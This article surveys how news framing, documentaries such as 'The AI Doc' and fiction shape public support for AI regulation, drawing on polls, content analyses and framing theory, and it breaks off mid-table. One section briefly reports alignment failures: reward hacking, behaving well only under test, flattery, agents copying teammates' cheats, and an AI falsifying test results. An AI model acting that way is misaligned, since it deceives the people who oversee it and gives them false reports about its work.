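# How films, television and news framing shape public support for AI regulation

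## What a media frame is and how support for AI regulation is measured

Media framing is the way journalists, screenwriters and documentary makers choose which aspects of a subject to emphasize. Political scientists and communication researchers have studied its effects on public opinion for about forty years, on subjects such as welfare, crime and nuclear power, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI). In the case of AI, they want to trace how a film or news story that emphasizes one harm or benefit changes people's beliefs about AI, and perhaps also what they want their government to do. In this debate, regulation usually means binding rules on how companies and public bodies build and use the technology.

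News coverage of AI in breast cancer screening is a small example. In January 2026 Swedish researchers published a trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. Euronews (2026) led with the prospect of finding aggressive cancers earlier. Smithsonian Magazine also reported earlier detection, along with fewer cancers surfacing between screenings and lighter workloads for doctors. England began a larger trial at 30 sites in November, and The Citizen, a South African newspaper, took the same angle in a wire story, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

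Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) presents the same kind of system rather differently. In it, the head of New York City's public hospitals tells a conference that "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI", at a large saving, if regulation allowed it.

Both kinds of story rest on the fact that a hospital with this software needs less of a radiologist's time for each scan. Kristina Lång, one of the Swedish researchers, described that as relief for an overworked profession, while the New York story presented it as a threat to the profession. Nobody wrote anything false, and Semafor even mentioned that the number of American radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that machines would soon replace them. But the New York story makes a law requiring a human to read every scan look like protection for people's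 jobs, while the Swedish results make it look more like a delay in getting a better test to patients.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that people tend to support AI where it seems to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and to doubt it where it seems to replace human judgement.

### Frames and framing effects

A frame is the choice of which aspect of a subject to stress, which influences what the audience considers. A framing effect is a difference in opinion between people who saw different frames of the same subject. The best way to measure one is to assign people to frames at random. Otherwise, the difference may have existed already, because people choose their own news. Someone who reads a lot about AI layoffs, for example, may have worried about them beforehand. Only 12.4% of the studies that Biały and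 colleagues collected used survey experiments, while nearly 60% were ordinary surveys. Most of these studies can therefore describe what people think about AI but can't show whether a story changed their opinions.

Psychologists also use "framing" in a narrower sense, to mean describing the same facts in different words. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that the safe programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die under it. Stories about AI rarely differ only in wording. A report on layoffs and a report on cancer detection contain different facts, and researchers call this kind of difference emphasis framing.

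### An attitude as a weighted sum

The standard account of emphasis framing comes from two American political scientists, Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in a 2007 review called *Framing Theory*. They borrowed a formula from psychology that treats an attitude as a sum:

A = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here A is a person's overall attitude towards something. Each i is a consideration, a reason to like or dislike it. The value vᵢ is how good or bad the thing looks on that consideration, and the weight wᵢ is how much the consideration counts for that person at that moment. The weights add up to one.

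A hypothetical reader has two thoughts about AI in hospitals. She scores its effect on jobs at −2 and its effect on medicine at +3. If she weights them equally, her attitude is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, so she is mildly in favour. Then she reads the New York story, which temporarily raises the weight on jobs to 0.7 and lowers the weight on medicine to 0.3. Her attitude becomes 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 3 = −0.5, so she is mildly against, although she has not changed her mind about what AI does to jobs or to medicine. Her attitude is zero when the weight on jobs is 0.6. If she had read about the Swedish trial instead, and the weights had moved just as far towards medicine, her attitude would have been +1.5. An experimenter who gave each story to half of a group of such readers would measure a framing effect of two points.

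The shift equals the weight that moves multiplied by the gap between the two values, here 0.2 × 5, or one point. So frames most affect people with mixed feelings. A reader who scores AI at −2 on both counts stays at −2 whichever story she reads.

Plain information changes the values and can leave the weights unchanged. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that cancers found between screenings fell by 12% in the Swedish trial, a drop small enough to be chance. A reader who learned this might lower her medicine score from +3 to +1. With equal weights, her overall opinion would then be 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, the same as under the jobs frame. A pollster who asked only for her overall opinion could not tell whether the frame or the information had changed it.

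These routes also mix in practice. Slothuus, a Danish political scientist, concluded that a frame can change opinion by changing how important a consideration seems or by changing its content, and that which of these happens depends partly on people's political awareness and values. For example, a story about a hospital chief who is thinking about replacing radiologists with AI stresses jobs, and it also tells many readers for the first time that a hospital is considering this.

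In Chong and Druckman's model, a frame can only add weight to a consideration already in a person's memory, and people who think hard about the matter will discount a frame that seems weak or irrelevant to them. For AI, both sides of the example are present in US public opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026. In that survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 19% expected a positive effect on the economy. Among people with jobs, 41% were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours.

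Attitudes to AI are only loosely related to support for regulating it, since someone can like the technology and still want rules for it. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% told the Center that government had done too little to regulate it. Among those who expected a very positive effect, 43% said the same.

### Other ways that media move opinion

Agenda setting is the tendency of people to think an issue is more important when it gets more coverage, whatever the coverage says. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder demonstrated it in the 1980s by editing evening news broadcasts. Viewers who saw a week of bulletins with extra stories on national defence came to rate defence as a more serious problem. Ten stories on hospital AI, half about layoffs and half about cures, might leave average opinion of AI unchanged but still make people think AI is a more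 important issue.

Priming occurs when heavy news coverage of an issue leads people to give it more weight in judging a leader or party. In Iyengar and Kinder's study, viewers gave the president's record on defence more weight when rating his overall performance. The equivalent for AI would be voters judging a president partly by what the White House did about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) after months of news stories about them.

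Cultivation is the gradual shaping of beliefs by years of watching the same kind of programme. George Gerbner, who developed the idea, argued that heavy television viewers come to think the real world resembles the one on screen, for instance in how violent it is. Decades of films about machines that turn on their makers could shape beliefs about AI in the same way. This is hard to prove because experimenters can't randomly assign people to watch twenty years of science fiction. The evidence is mostly correlations between what people watch and what they believe, and these may arise because people's beliefs influence what they choose to watch.

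Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which may lower a viewer's resistance to its message. A viewer worried about whether the heroine will escape a murderous computer is less likely to question whether a computer would try to kill her. A film could therefore change opinion more than a news report with the same emphasis, even though the viewer knows the plot is invented.

### What polls call support

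Pollsters and journalists use "support for AI regulation" to mean several things, including the belief that AI needs regulation in general and approval of a specific rule. A person can hold one of these views without the other. Both are ways of saying yes to regulation when asked. Priority, which researchers also call salience, is instead how highly a person ranks an issue against others competing for the government's time.

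A hypothetical survey respondent strongly agrees that AI needs regulation, favours a law requiring a radiologist to read every mammogram, and ranks AI ninth among ten national problems. After reading about the Swedish trial, he turns against the radiologist law, but he still wants AI regulated and still ranks it ninth. The next year, a recession pushes AI down to tenth on his list, although his opinion of AI hasn't changed. Meanwhile, a documentary persuades his neighbour, who had never thought about the matter, that AI needs regulation in principle. She has no view on mammograms, and AI ranks no higher on her own list than before. A headline writer could describe any one of these changes as a shift in support for AI regulation.

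Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured general support for AI regulation separately from choices between particular designs. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. They first asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the neutral point. The average was 5.28.

After that came a conjoint experiment, a method in which people choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. A proposal aimed either at people's safety or at innovation, came either from government or from technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation ones, a gap about four times as large as the gap on either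 of the other features. All seven countries leaned towards safety, though in China the tendency was too weak to rule out chance. On the other features the countries parted ways:

| Country | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Government | International |
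| United States | 5.40 | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | No clear preference | International |

Brazilians and Germans agree almost equally that AI requires regulation but disagree about who should write it. Respondents gave even the less popular features average ratings above the neutral point, which Lundgren and Tallberg read as a sign that support is broad and does not depend on particular institutions. But if respondents also favor a proposal that technology firms draw up to speed innovation, then "regulation" covers very different policies. A high average on the general question would then be weak evidence of which law people would accept once it involved trade-offs and faced opposition.

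The sample came from online panels, and only about 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of mostly American and British research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when. They found general support for regulation but low to middling trust in technology companies, and trust in governments was often not high either. That combination may be one reason why a person supports regulation but opposes the agency that would carry it out.

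### The 2026 baseline and the ceiling effect

The Annenberg Public Policy Center worded the question differently, asking Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. A majority of every party group said too little, though the size of the majority varied. The margin of error was ±3.5 points.

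This question measures the gap between the regulation people want and what they think exists. If Congress passed a strong law, the 65% would presumably fall even if nobody wanted less regulation. The question also groups people who want labels on AI-generated pictures with people who want to shut AI companies down.

Figures this high create a ceiling effect, in which a message has little room to raise support further. To raise the share answering "too little" from 65% to 75%, a story has to persuade 10 of the remaining 35 people in every hundred, more than a quarter of them. Starting from 30%, the same gain requires persuading only one in seven of the rest. The seven-point scale has the same problem, because anyone already at 7 cannot register a stronger opinion. The American average of 5.40 is 1.6 points from the top and 4.4 from the bottom, so a message against regulation has far more room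 to lower it than a message for regulation has to raise it.

This is arithmetic rather than a finding of either survey, and it affects how to read experiments. A small rise in support after an alarming story may mean that the story was weak or that the audience already agreed. But a third of Americans still don't say there is too little regulation, so a ceiling can explain a small effect more easily than no effect. That third may also be harder to persuade than the rest. Among the most optimistic respondents, 53% thought the current level of regulation was about right, though this figure is rough because they were only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people.

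Support might also barely move because the considerations in the weighted sum that matter for regulation are mostly harms, of very different kinds. Present harms are those that AI already causes, or that the media widely report it to cause, such as deepfakes, biased decisions, lost jobs and harm to children. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. A failure of alignment can cause ordinary damage now, and it is also one of the main ways researchers fear extinction could happen.

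For most people, all of these harms count in favour of rules. Suppose someone scores regulation at +2 for protecting jobs and +3 for reducing extinction risk, and weights the two equally. The total is +2.5. A jobs frame that shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers it to +2.3, a change that few polls could detect. Emphasising one harm instead of the other has little effect on support because the two scores are close, but it could still considerably change which rules people ask for.

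The priority people give AI has more room to rise than their support for regulating it, because AI ranks low when pollsters ask Americans to name the country's most important problems. Researchers studying how a story affects opinion therefore learn more by asking people to rank AI against inflation or health care, or asking whether they support a specific rule at a stated cost, than by asking whether AI should be regulated.

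## Which AI harms films, documentaries and news put first

A story about lost jobs can change how much weight people give to jobs only if they come across it, so researchers have tried to count how often each harm appears in the news and on screen. They use content analysis, recording the same features of each article, programme or film in a sample.

### How a content analysis works

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched five widely read US newspapers for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 2,485 articles from January 2009 to September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399, keeping each newspaper's and each year's share the same. The New York Times had published 1,475 of the 2,485 articles, so the results describe its coverage much more than that of the other four newspapers.

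Chuan and colleagues then wrote a coding scheme, a list of questions with fixed answers that a coder fills in for every article. The questions covered the main topic, the risks and benefits, how specifically the article discussed each one, the overall tone and the people quoted. The scheme limits what a study can find. This one had categories for lost jobs, bias and privacy but none for electricity use, so coders had no way to record that an article was about how much power computers use.

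Three graduate students coded the articles. The researchers tested them on 40 articles to check that they coded consistently. Their agreement averaged 0.8 on an index that corrects for chance matches, which on a yes-or-no question means giving the same answer for about 82% of articles.

Allowing for luck matters most with rare subjects. Suppose two coders look for mentions of extinction in 100 articles. Both find one in 4 articles, both find none in 90, and they disagree about the other 6, three each way. They agree on 94% of the articles, which sounds excellent, but they would have agreed on most of them anyway because most articles don't mention extinction. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

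α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 0.06. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the coders had assigned the same labels at random, here about 0.13. Alpha is therefore about 0.54, well below the 0.8 that researchers usually want.

Researchers now give much of this work to language models. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news from 27 countries, two people sorted 1,060 short descriptions of harm into categories and agreed closely (an alpha of 0.97). The researchers then gave the same descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. They therefore reported only the six of their twelve categories in which the model caught at least 70% of the cases. They dropped the concentration of power, so the study has no figure for how often journalists write about it.

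Even a careful count of articles gives each one equal weight, whether a hundred people read it or a million. It also can't separate journalists' choices from events, since a rise in deepfake stories may mean only that criminals made more deepfakes. A count can't show that coverage changed anyone's opinion either, and Chuan and colleagues state that they assume no causal link between the two.

### News coverage up to 2024

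Early studies describe press coverage as fairly friendly to AI. Chuan and colleagues found at least one benefit in 52.9% of articles and at least one risk in 47.6%. The gap is narrow, with 96 articles discussing only benefits and 89 only risks. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and lost privacy. Journalists described these risks quite specifically but were vague about threats to human existence. Almost two thirds of the articles quoted someone from a company.

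Other early studies had broadly similar findings. Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of New York Times coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for health care, according to the summary in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). In *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis on three newspapers and a cable news network, the two most common frames were "social progress" and Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster, and most stories were positive. Saba Rebecca Brause and her coauthors later reviewed 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic focus, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

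Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to group 3,098 articles from The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo by distinctive vocabulary. They then identified 14 frames from the groups, rather than starting with a list of frames. They found that coverage became more critical from 2010 to 2021. This method can reveal a frame that nobody expected, but a person still has to decide what each cluster of words means.

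ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought AI into general news. Roe and Perkins collected 671 British headlines from early 2023 and found no strong political polarisation. A 2018 British study by Brennen had found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a headline shows less of a newspaper's emphasis than a whole article does.

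The largest counts come from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, which draws on 16,312 articles that reported some AI harm in the free English-language press between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in several categories. About half (50.6%) dealt with what the researchers call societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception. About a third (32.9%) dealt with legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, which include extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental risks in 1.9%.

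*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a similar study of six countries, found that the emphasis on different harms varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about AI's negative effects, compared with 37.3% of American and 25.1% of Israeli ones. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge readers are likely to be underrepresented.

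They also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 24.9% in left-leaning ones, but the articles covered different cases. Right-leaning outlets reported on chatbots that seemed biased against conservatives and an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a face-recognition error.

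Safety stories split in a similar way. Left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose guardrails users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI wiping out humankind. A single percentage for "AI safety" hides this difference. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

### Deepfakes, jobs, children, extinction and data centres by 2026

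*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) has the broadest recent count of media coverage of AI. Sanchis works for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for corporate clients. Its analysts assessed 6,006 articles published by 500 major outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Positive coverage fell from 57% in 2025 to 47%, and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%. Mentions of risk rose from 28% to 33% of all mentions of risks or opportunities. Some of these changes may come from a difference in samples, since the 2025 study covered 12,000 articles from 37 markets, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026).

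In 2025 the leading risk in the coverage was AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight. By early 2026 cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance had overtaken it. The table lists her figures beside those from the earlier studies.

| Harm | 2009–2018, five US newspapers (Chuan and colleagues) | 2022–2024, 27 countries (*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*) | January–June 2026, 45 markets (Sanchis) |
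|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and misinformation | No separate category | 18.5% (deception and manipulation) | 19% |
| Jobs | Among the three commonest risks | 25.3% (all economic risks) | 20% |
| Children | No category | Part of the 8.3% for unsafe content | No separate category |
| Extinction and loss of control | Present but vague | 7.2% | 13% (AI beyond human oversight) |
| Environment, including data centres | No category | 1.9% | 4% (share of objections to AI) |

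The rows can't be read as trends because the two sets of figures measure different things. The 2022–2024 figures are shares of articles, so one article can count in several rows. Sanchis's figures are shares of all the causes of distrust raised in the coverage, except the 4%, which is a share of objections. Under her method, one harm's share can rise only if another's falls, even if journalists write more about both. Her oversight category is also much wider than extinction, because it would include an unsupervised trading program.

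The trend is clearer for some harms than for others. Stories linking company bosses to layoffs made up 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI, and just over half of those stories were negative. Coverage of young people turned to shrinking graduate jobs, deepfakes, loneliness and AI companions, and governments and teachers called for more protection. Reports on large AI investments focused more on infrastructure costs and environmental impact than before, although environmental concerns were still a small share of the objections.

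Deepfakes are much more prominent in lists of AI incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) uses the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of news reports about AI mishaps. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while the category that includes chatbot-induced delusions grew. Security researchers at Cybernews counted 179 deepfakes among the database's 346 incidents for 2025, or 52%, according to Voice&Data (2026). Sanchis puts misinformation and deepfakes together at 19%.

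Much of that gap arises because incident databases record specific events that have already happened. A fake video has a date, a victim and usually a news story, while a slow loss of entry-level jobs has none of these, and extinction can't appear in such a database. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), its categories are editorial groupings and do not measure how often each harm occurs. One of its 2026 roundups included a deliberate search for locally reported cases, which affected the mix of cases.

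The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, tracks media reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety, synthetic media, privacy and health. Some themes gained a share of coverage, while others came and went or declined. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents seem to get more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This can happen when all AI news grows faster than incident coverage. For example, if incident stories rise from 100 to 150 a month while all AI stories rise from 1,000 to 2,000, the share drops from 10% to 7.5%. Agenda setting depends on how much coverage people see, so the rise to 150 may matter more than the falling percentage.

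Smaller studies from 2025 and 2026 support the view that most news concerns the present. *Disappointment or hype* (2026) reports that three leading American dailies covered AI cautiously and emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. Their tone was more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. For the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), coders read 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and judged 47% positive and 32% neutral. Articles about companies adopting AI would probably lean positive in any country.

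News stories about other topics can still raise existential fears about AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that writers in all three newspapers studied compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. An article about chip exports that makes this comparison in one sentence would probably count as a geopolitics story, though readers may mainly remember the comparison.

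### Plots and villains in fiction

Scholars have mostly studied fiction by sorting plots into types. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their humanity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope for machines that satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up. The romance with an operating system in *Her* (2013) fits the fear that people will stop needing one another, and *The Terminator* (1984) is the standard example of a machine uprising.

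This scheme shows the range of stories but not how common each one is. The belief that films are mainly about murderous machines is based largely on famous examples. Researchers have counted other things, such as who builds the machines. Cave, Dihal and two colleagues examined 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020 and found 116 AI scientists and engineers, nine of them women.

Still, screenwriters probably prefer a machine with intentions, because a plot needs a character who wants something and someone who stands in the way. A computer with a plan can lie, bargain and chase people, and the film can end when someone switches it off. Hiring software that marks down applicants from certain postcodes is much harder to film. Its victims don't know one another, most never learn what happened, and there is no villain to defeat. A voice or a face also leads viewers to assume there is a mind behind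 it. Film-makers often strengthen this effect with eerie music, which *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) connects to the idea of an AI uprising.

In some films, the AI villain's behavior comes from a design fault. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of the crew. The sequel explains that officials had ordered it to hide the mission's purpose, which conflicted with its basic function of reporting information accurately. The doll in *M3GAN* (2022) starts killing after her inventor tells her to protect a girl from harm. In both stories, people gave a powerful system badly thought-out instructions, which is an alignment problem. But the audience spends most of the running time watching a menacing character, and may well leave thinking that the danger comes from malice.

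### Two documentaries of 2026

Two documentaries about AI premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026, and their makers put very different harms first.

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, follows Roher, who is about to become a father and worries about the world his child will inherit. He talks first to people who expect catastrophe, then to enthusiasts, then to people who might help him decide which side is right, and finally to the heads of the AI companies. The film puts extinction and misery first and presents the benefits of AI as a reply.

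In her essay film *Ghost in the Machine*, Valerie Veatch uses archive footage and interviews with about three dozen experts to trace today's AI systems back to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, and further back to the links between early statistics and eugenics. The present-day harms she covers are environmental damage, exploitative labour, and racist and sexist output.

The sharpest criticism of Roher's film comes from someone who appears in both. Emily M. Bender, a linguist and a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote about them with the journalist Decca Muldowney. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call *The AI Doc* "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". Their case has several parts:

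- Roher lets claims pass without checking them. One speaker says that AI generates images "from scratch", when such systems depend on huge collections of existing images.
- The film treats very different technologies as one thing called AI, and mixes them with systems that exist only in predictions.
- The director appears to move from one camp to the next, but many clips in the third part come from interviews that viewers have already seen.

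The complaint about fact-checking is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of extinction. The objection to giving "doomers" and "boosters" so much time is harder to separate from Bender's position that both groups exaggerate what AI can do. Anyone who considers advanced AI a serious danger will see those interviews as the point of the film. Muldowney and Bender also mention a review that found *Ghost in the Machine* behind the times. They reply that historical context stays relevant when companies change their marketing. That is fair, though a viewer who wants to know what the newest systems can do will probably need another film.

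Roher defends his film as an honest record of alarm. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview from October, he said he was "really scared" and was struggling to live with what he had learned. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who appears in the film, told the same programme that companies and countries are in an arms race. He thinks the race will change only when they fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. By this reasoning, a film has to put catastrophe first, because only a danger to everyone gives rivals a reason to stop.

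The campaign around the film covers more than the film's opening does. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page lists seven principles, including testing before release, legal liability for AI companies, limits on designing AI to seem human, and others on meaningful work, personal data and international limits. None of them mentions extinction. So the film may get viewers thinking about extinction risk and then send them to principles that deal mostly with present harms.

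*The AI Doc* opened in American cinemas on 27 March and later came to the streaming service Peacock. In September it arrived on Netflix and other platforms, where hundreds of millions of people could see it, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). *Ghost in the Machine* streams on the PBS Documentaries channel on YouTube, on Amazon Prime and on Kinema, and its makers invite people to host screenings. This information doesn't show how many people watched either film or finished it, and experiments would be needed to find out whether such films change viewers' opinions.

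### Alignment problems that rarely reach the screen

Between the killer robot and the fake video lies a group of problems that take up much of alignment researchers' time:

- Developers train systems by scoring their behaviour, and a system may find a way to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon collecting bonus points and never finished the race.
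- A system may learn a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. In one experiment researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran to the right-hand end anyway.
- A system that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.
- People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings can produce flattery instead of accuracy.
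- Supervisors may be unable to check long or specialised work, and so end up rewarding whatever looks right.
- Systems that work in groups may copy cheating from one another.

Sumer Vaid documented the last of these in November 2026, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*. He ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

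In this hypothetical case, the company receives false reports that its software works. Nothing about this resembles an uprising. A journalist could explain it in a paragraph, but there is no obvious victim and nothing to show in a picture.

It is hard to tell how rare these stories are, because coding schemes tend to group them with other harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* puts misalignment in its existential category, alongside human extinction. Allaham and colleagues have a broader category for safety, failures and limitations, which covers a fifth of American articles and includes both weak chatbot guardrails and human extinction. Neither study would separately count a report about an AI that altered its own test results. It is plausible that such stories are scarce, and the small shares of both studies' nearest categories fit that claim, but none of the studies described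 here counts them directly.

Experts do complain that some AI stories are missing, but mostly not these. In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and AI ethics. The interviewees, one of whom spoke of a "story crisis", agreed that stories swing between AI as a miracle cure and AI as a menace, and blamed the media, science fiction and big technology companies for seeking attention. They wanted more stories about everyday uses such as cooking, gardening and logistics, and about care for elderly people, care for the environment, racism and inequality.

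The researchers acknowledge that they recorded what a community of specialists believed about AI stories and did not examine the stories themselves. The interviews also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release. If *Disappointment or hype* is right about American dailies, journalists have since supplied much of the ordinary, present-day coverage that the interviewees said was missing. *Ghost in the Machine* tells the story about racism and power that several of them wanted. The interviewees' complaint is more accurate for film drama than for newspapers.

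The argument that alignment stories are missing must rest instead on the nature of the problems and on how counts of news stories group them. If people mostly hear about misalignment in stories about the end of humanity, those who dismiss extinction as science fiction are likely to dismiss misalignment too, including cases where an AI system gives a company false test results.

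## What films and series do to views of AI

Writers on AI often assume that Hollywood has taught the public to fear it. Ed Finn, in an article for The New York Times, called killer-robot stories a dangerous way to think about AI because "the stories we tell influence the decisions we make", according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers. The usual form of this claim has four steps:

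1. Films and series mostly show hostile machines.
2. Viewers absorb that picture.
3. Viewers come to fear real AI.
4. Their fear makes them want governments to restrain it.

Fewer viewers remain after each step. If half of those remaining passed each of the last three steps, only one viewer in eight would want restraint because of a film.

### What viewers remember

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 US residents in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. They had no count of how often films make AI the villain, so they asked respondents which images they associated with AI on screen. Helpful robots were ticked by 647 respondents and killer robots by 527.

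Even the *Terminator* films divided respondents, with about 35% calling the portrayal of AI negative, 16% positive and 40% mixed. Positive and negative ratings of *Black Mirror*, a series of separate and mostly bleak stories about technology, tied at 26% each, perhaps because people had different episodes in mind. So audiences are familiar with hostile machines, but at least as familiar with friendly ones.

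For the second step, researchers can ask people what they think of when they hear the term. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked a representative sample of 1,936 US adults this in March 2020 and let them answer in their own words. General answers such as "robots" or "computers" made up 48% of responses. Another 13% of people described AI as dangerous or out of control, and 9% described it as helpful. Only 11% mentioned a film or series. Thirty-five people named *Terminator* or its murderous computer network, Skynet, and 56 (under 3%) mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

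People who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to mention a film, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. They seem to remember the stories without treating them as forecasts. But many answers were a single word, and a longer conversation might have brought out other ideas. "Robots" may be a popular answer partly because of films, since most of the AI that people use has no body.

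### Fans and non-fans

The third and fourth steps predict that people who watch more science fiction will be warier of AI. In August 2020 the University of Delaware published results from the same March survey that suggest the opposite. Among frequent viewers of science fiction, 67% wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm.

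The survey report *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents supported developing AI, but a majority also favoured regulating it. The published comparison between fans and non-fans covers views on development but not regulation, so it is stronger evidence against the third step than against the fourth.

Nader and colleagues studied whether people's beliefs about AI were linked to where they learned about it. People who said they got information from entertainment were somewhat more likely than others to think that AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance. People who got information from the news showed much the same pattern. People who learned from entertainment did not differ significantly from others in whether they thought AI could take over the world, the belief closest to the plot of *Terminator*.

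Nader and colleagues reported that people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were more likely to believe AI could take over the world, but the evidence for this link is weaker than it looks. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24%) held that belief, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found them unrealistic. The paper gives a p-value of 0.005, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear by chance once in 200 times if the two groups did not really differ. But a standard chi-square test on the published counts gives about 0.19, or nearly one in five.

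The same comparison showed a much larger gap in optimism than in fear. Among people who took a side, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who did not.

### Why fans may differ from everyone else

None of this proves that science fiction makes people like AI, since people who already enjoy technology probably choose to watch more of it. That taste could even hide a harmful effect of the films. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people are technology enthusiasts, that enthusiasts watch far more science fiction, and that watching it lowers support for AI development by five percentage points in everyone:

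| Group | Viewers | Support among viewers | Non-viewers | Support among non-viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 300 | 75% | 100 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 200 | 45% | 400 | 50% |
| Total | 500 | 63% | 500 | 56% |

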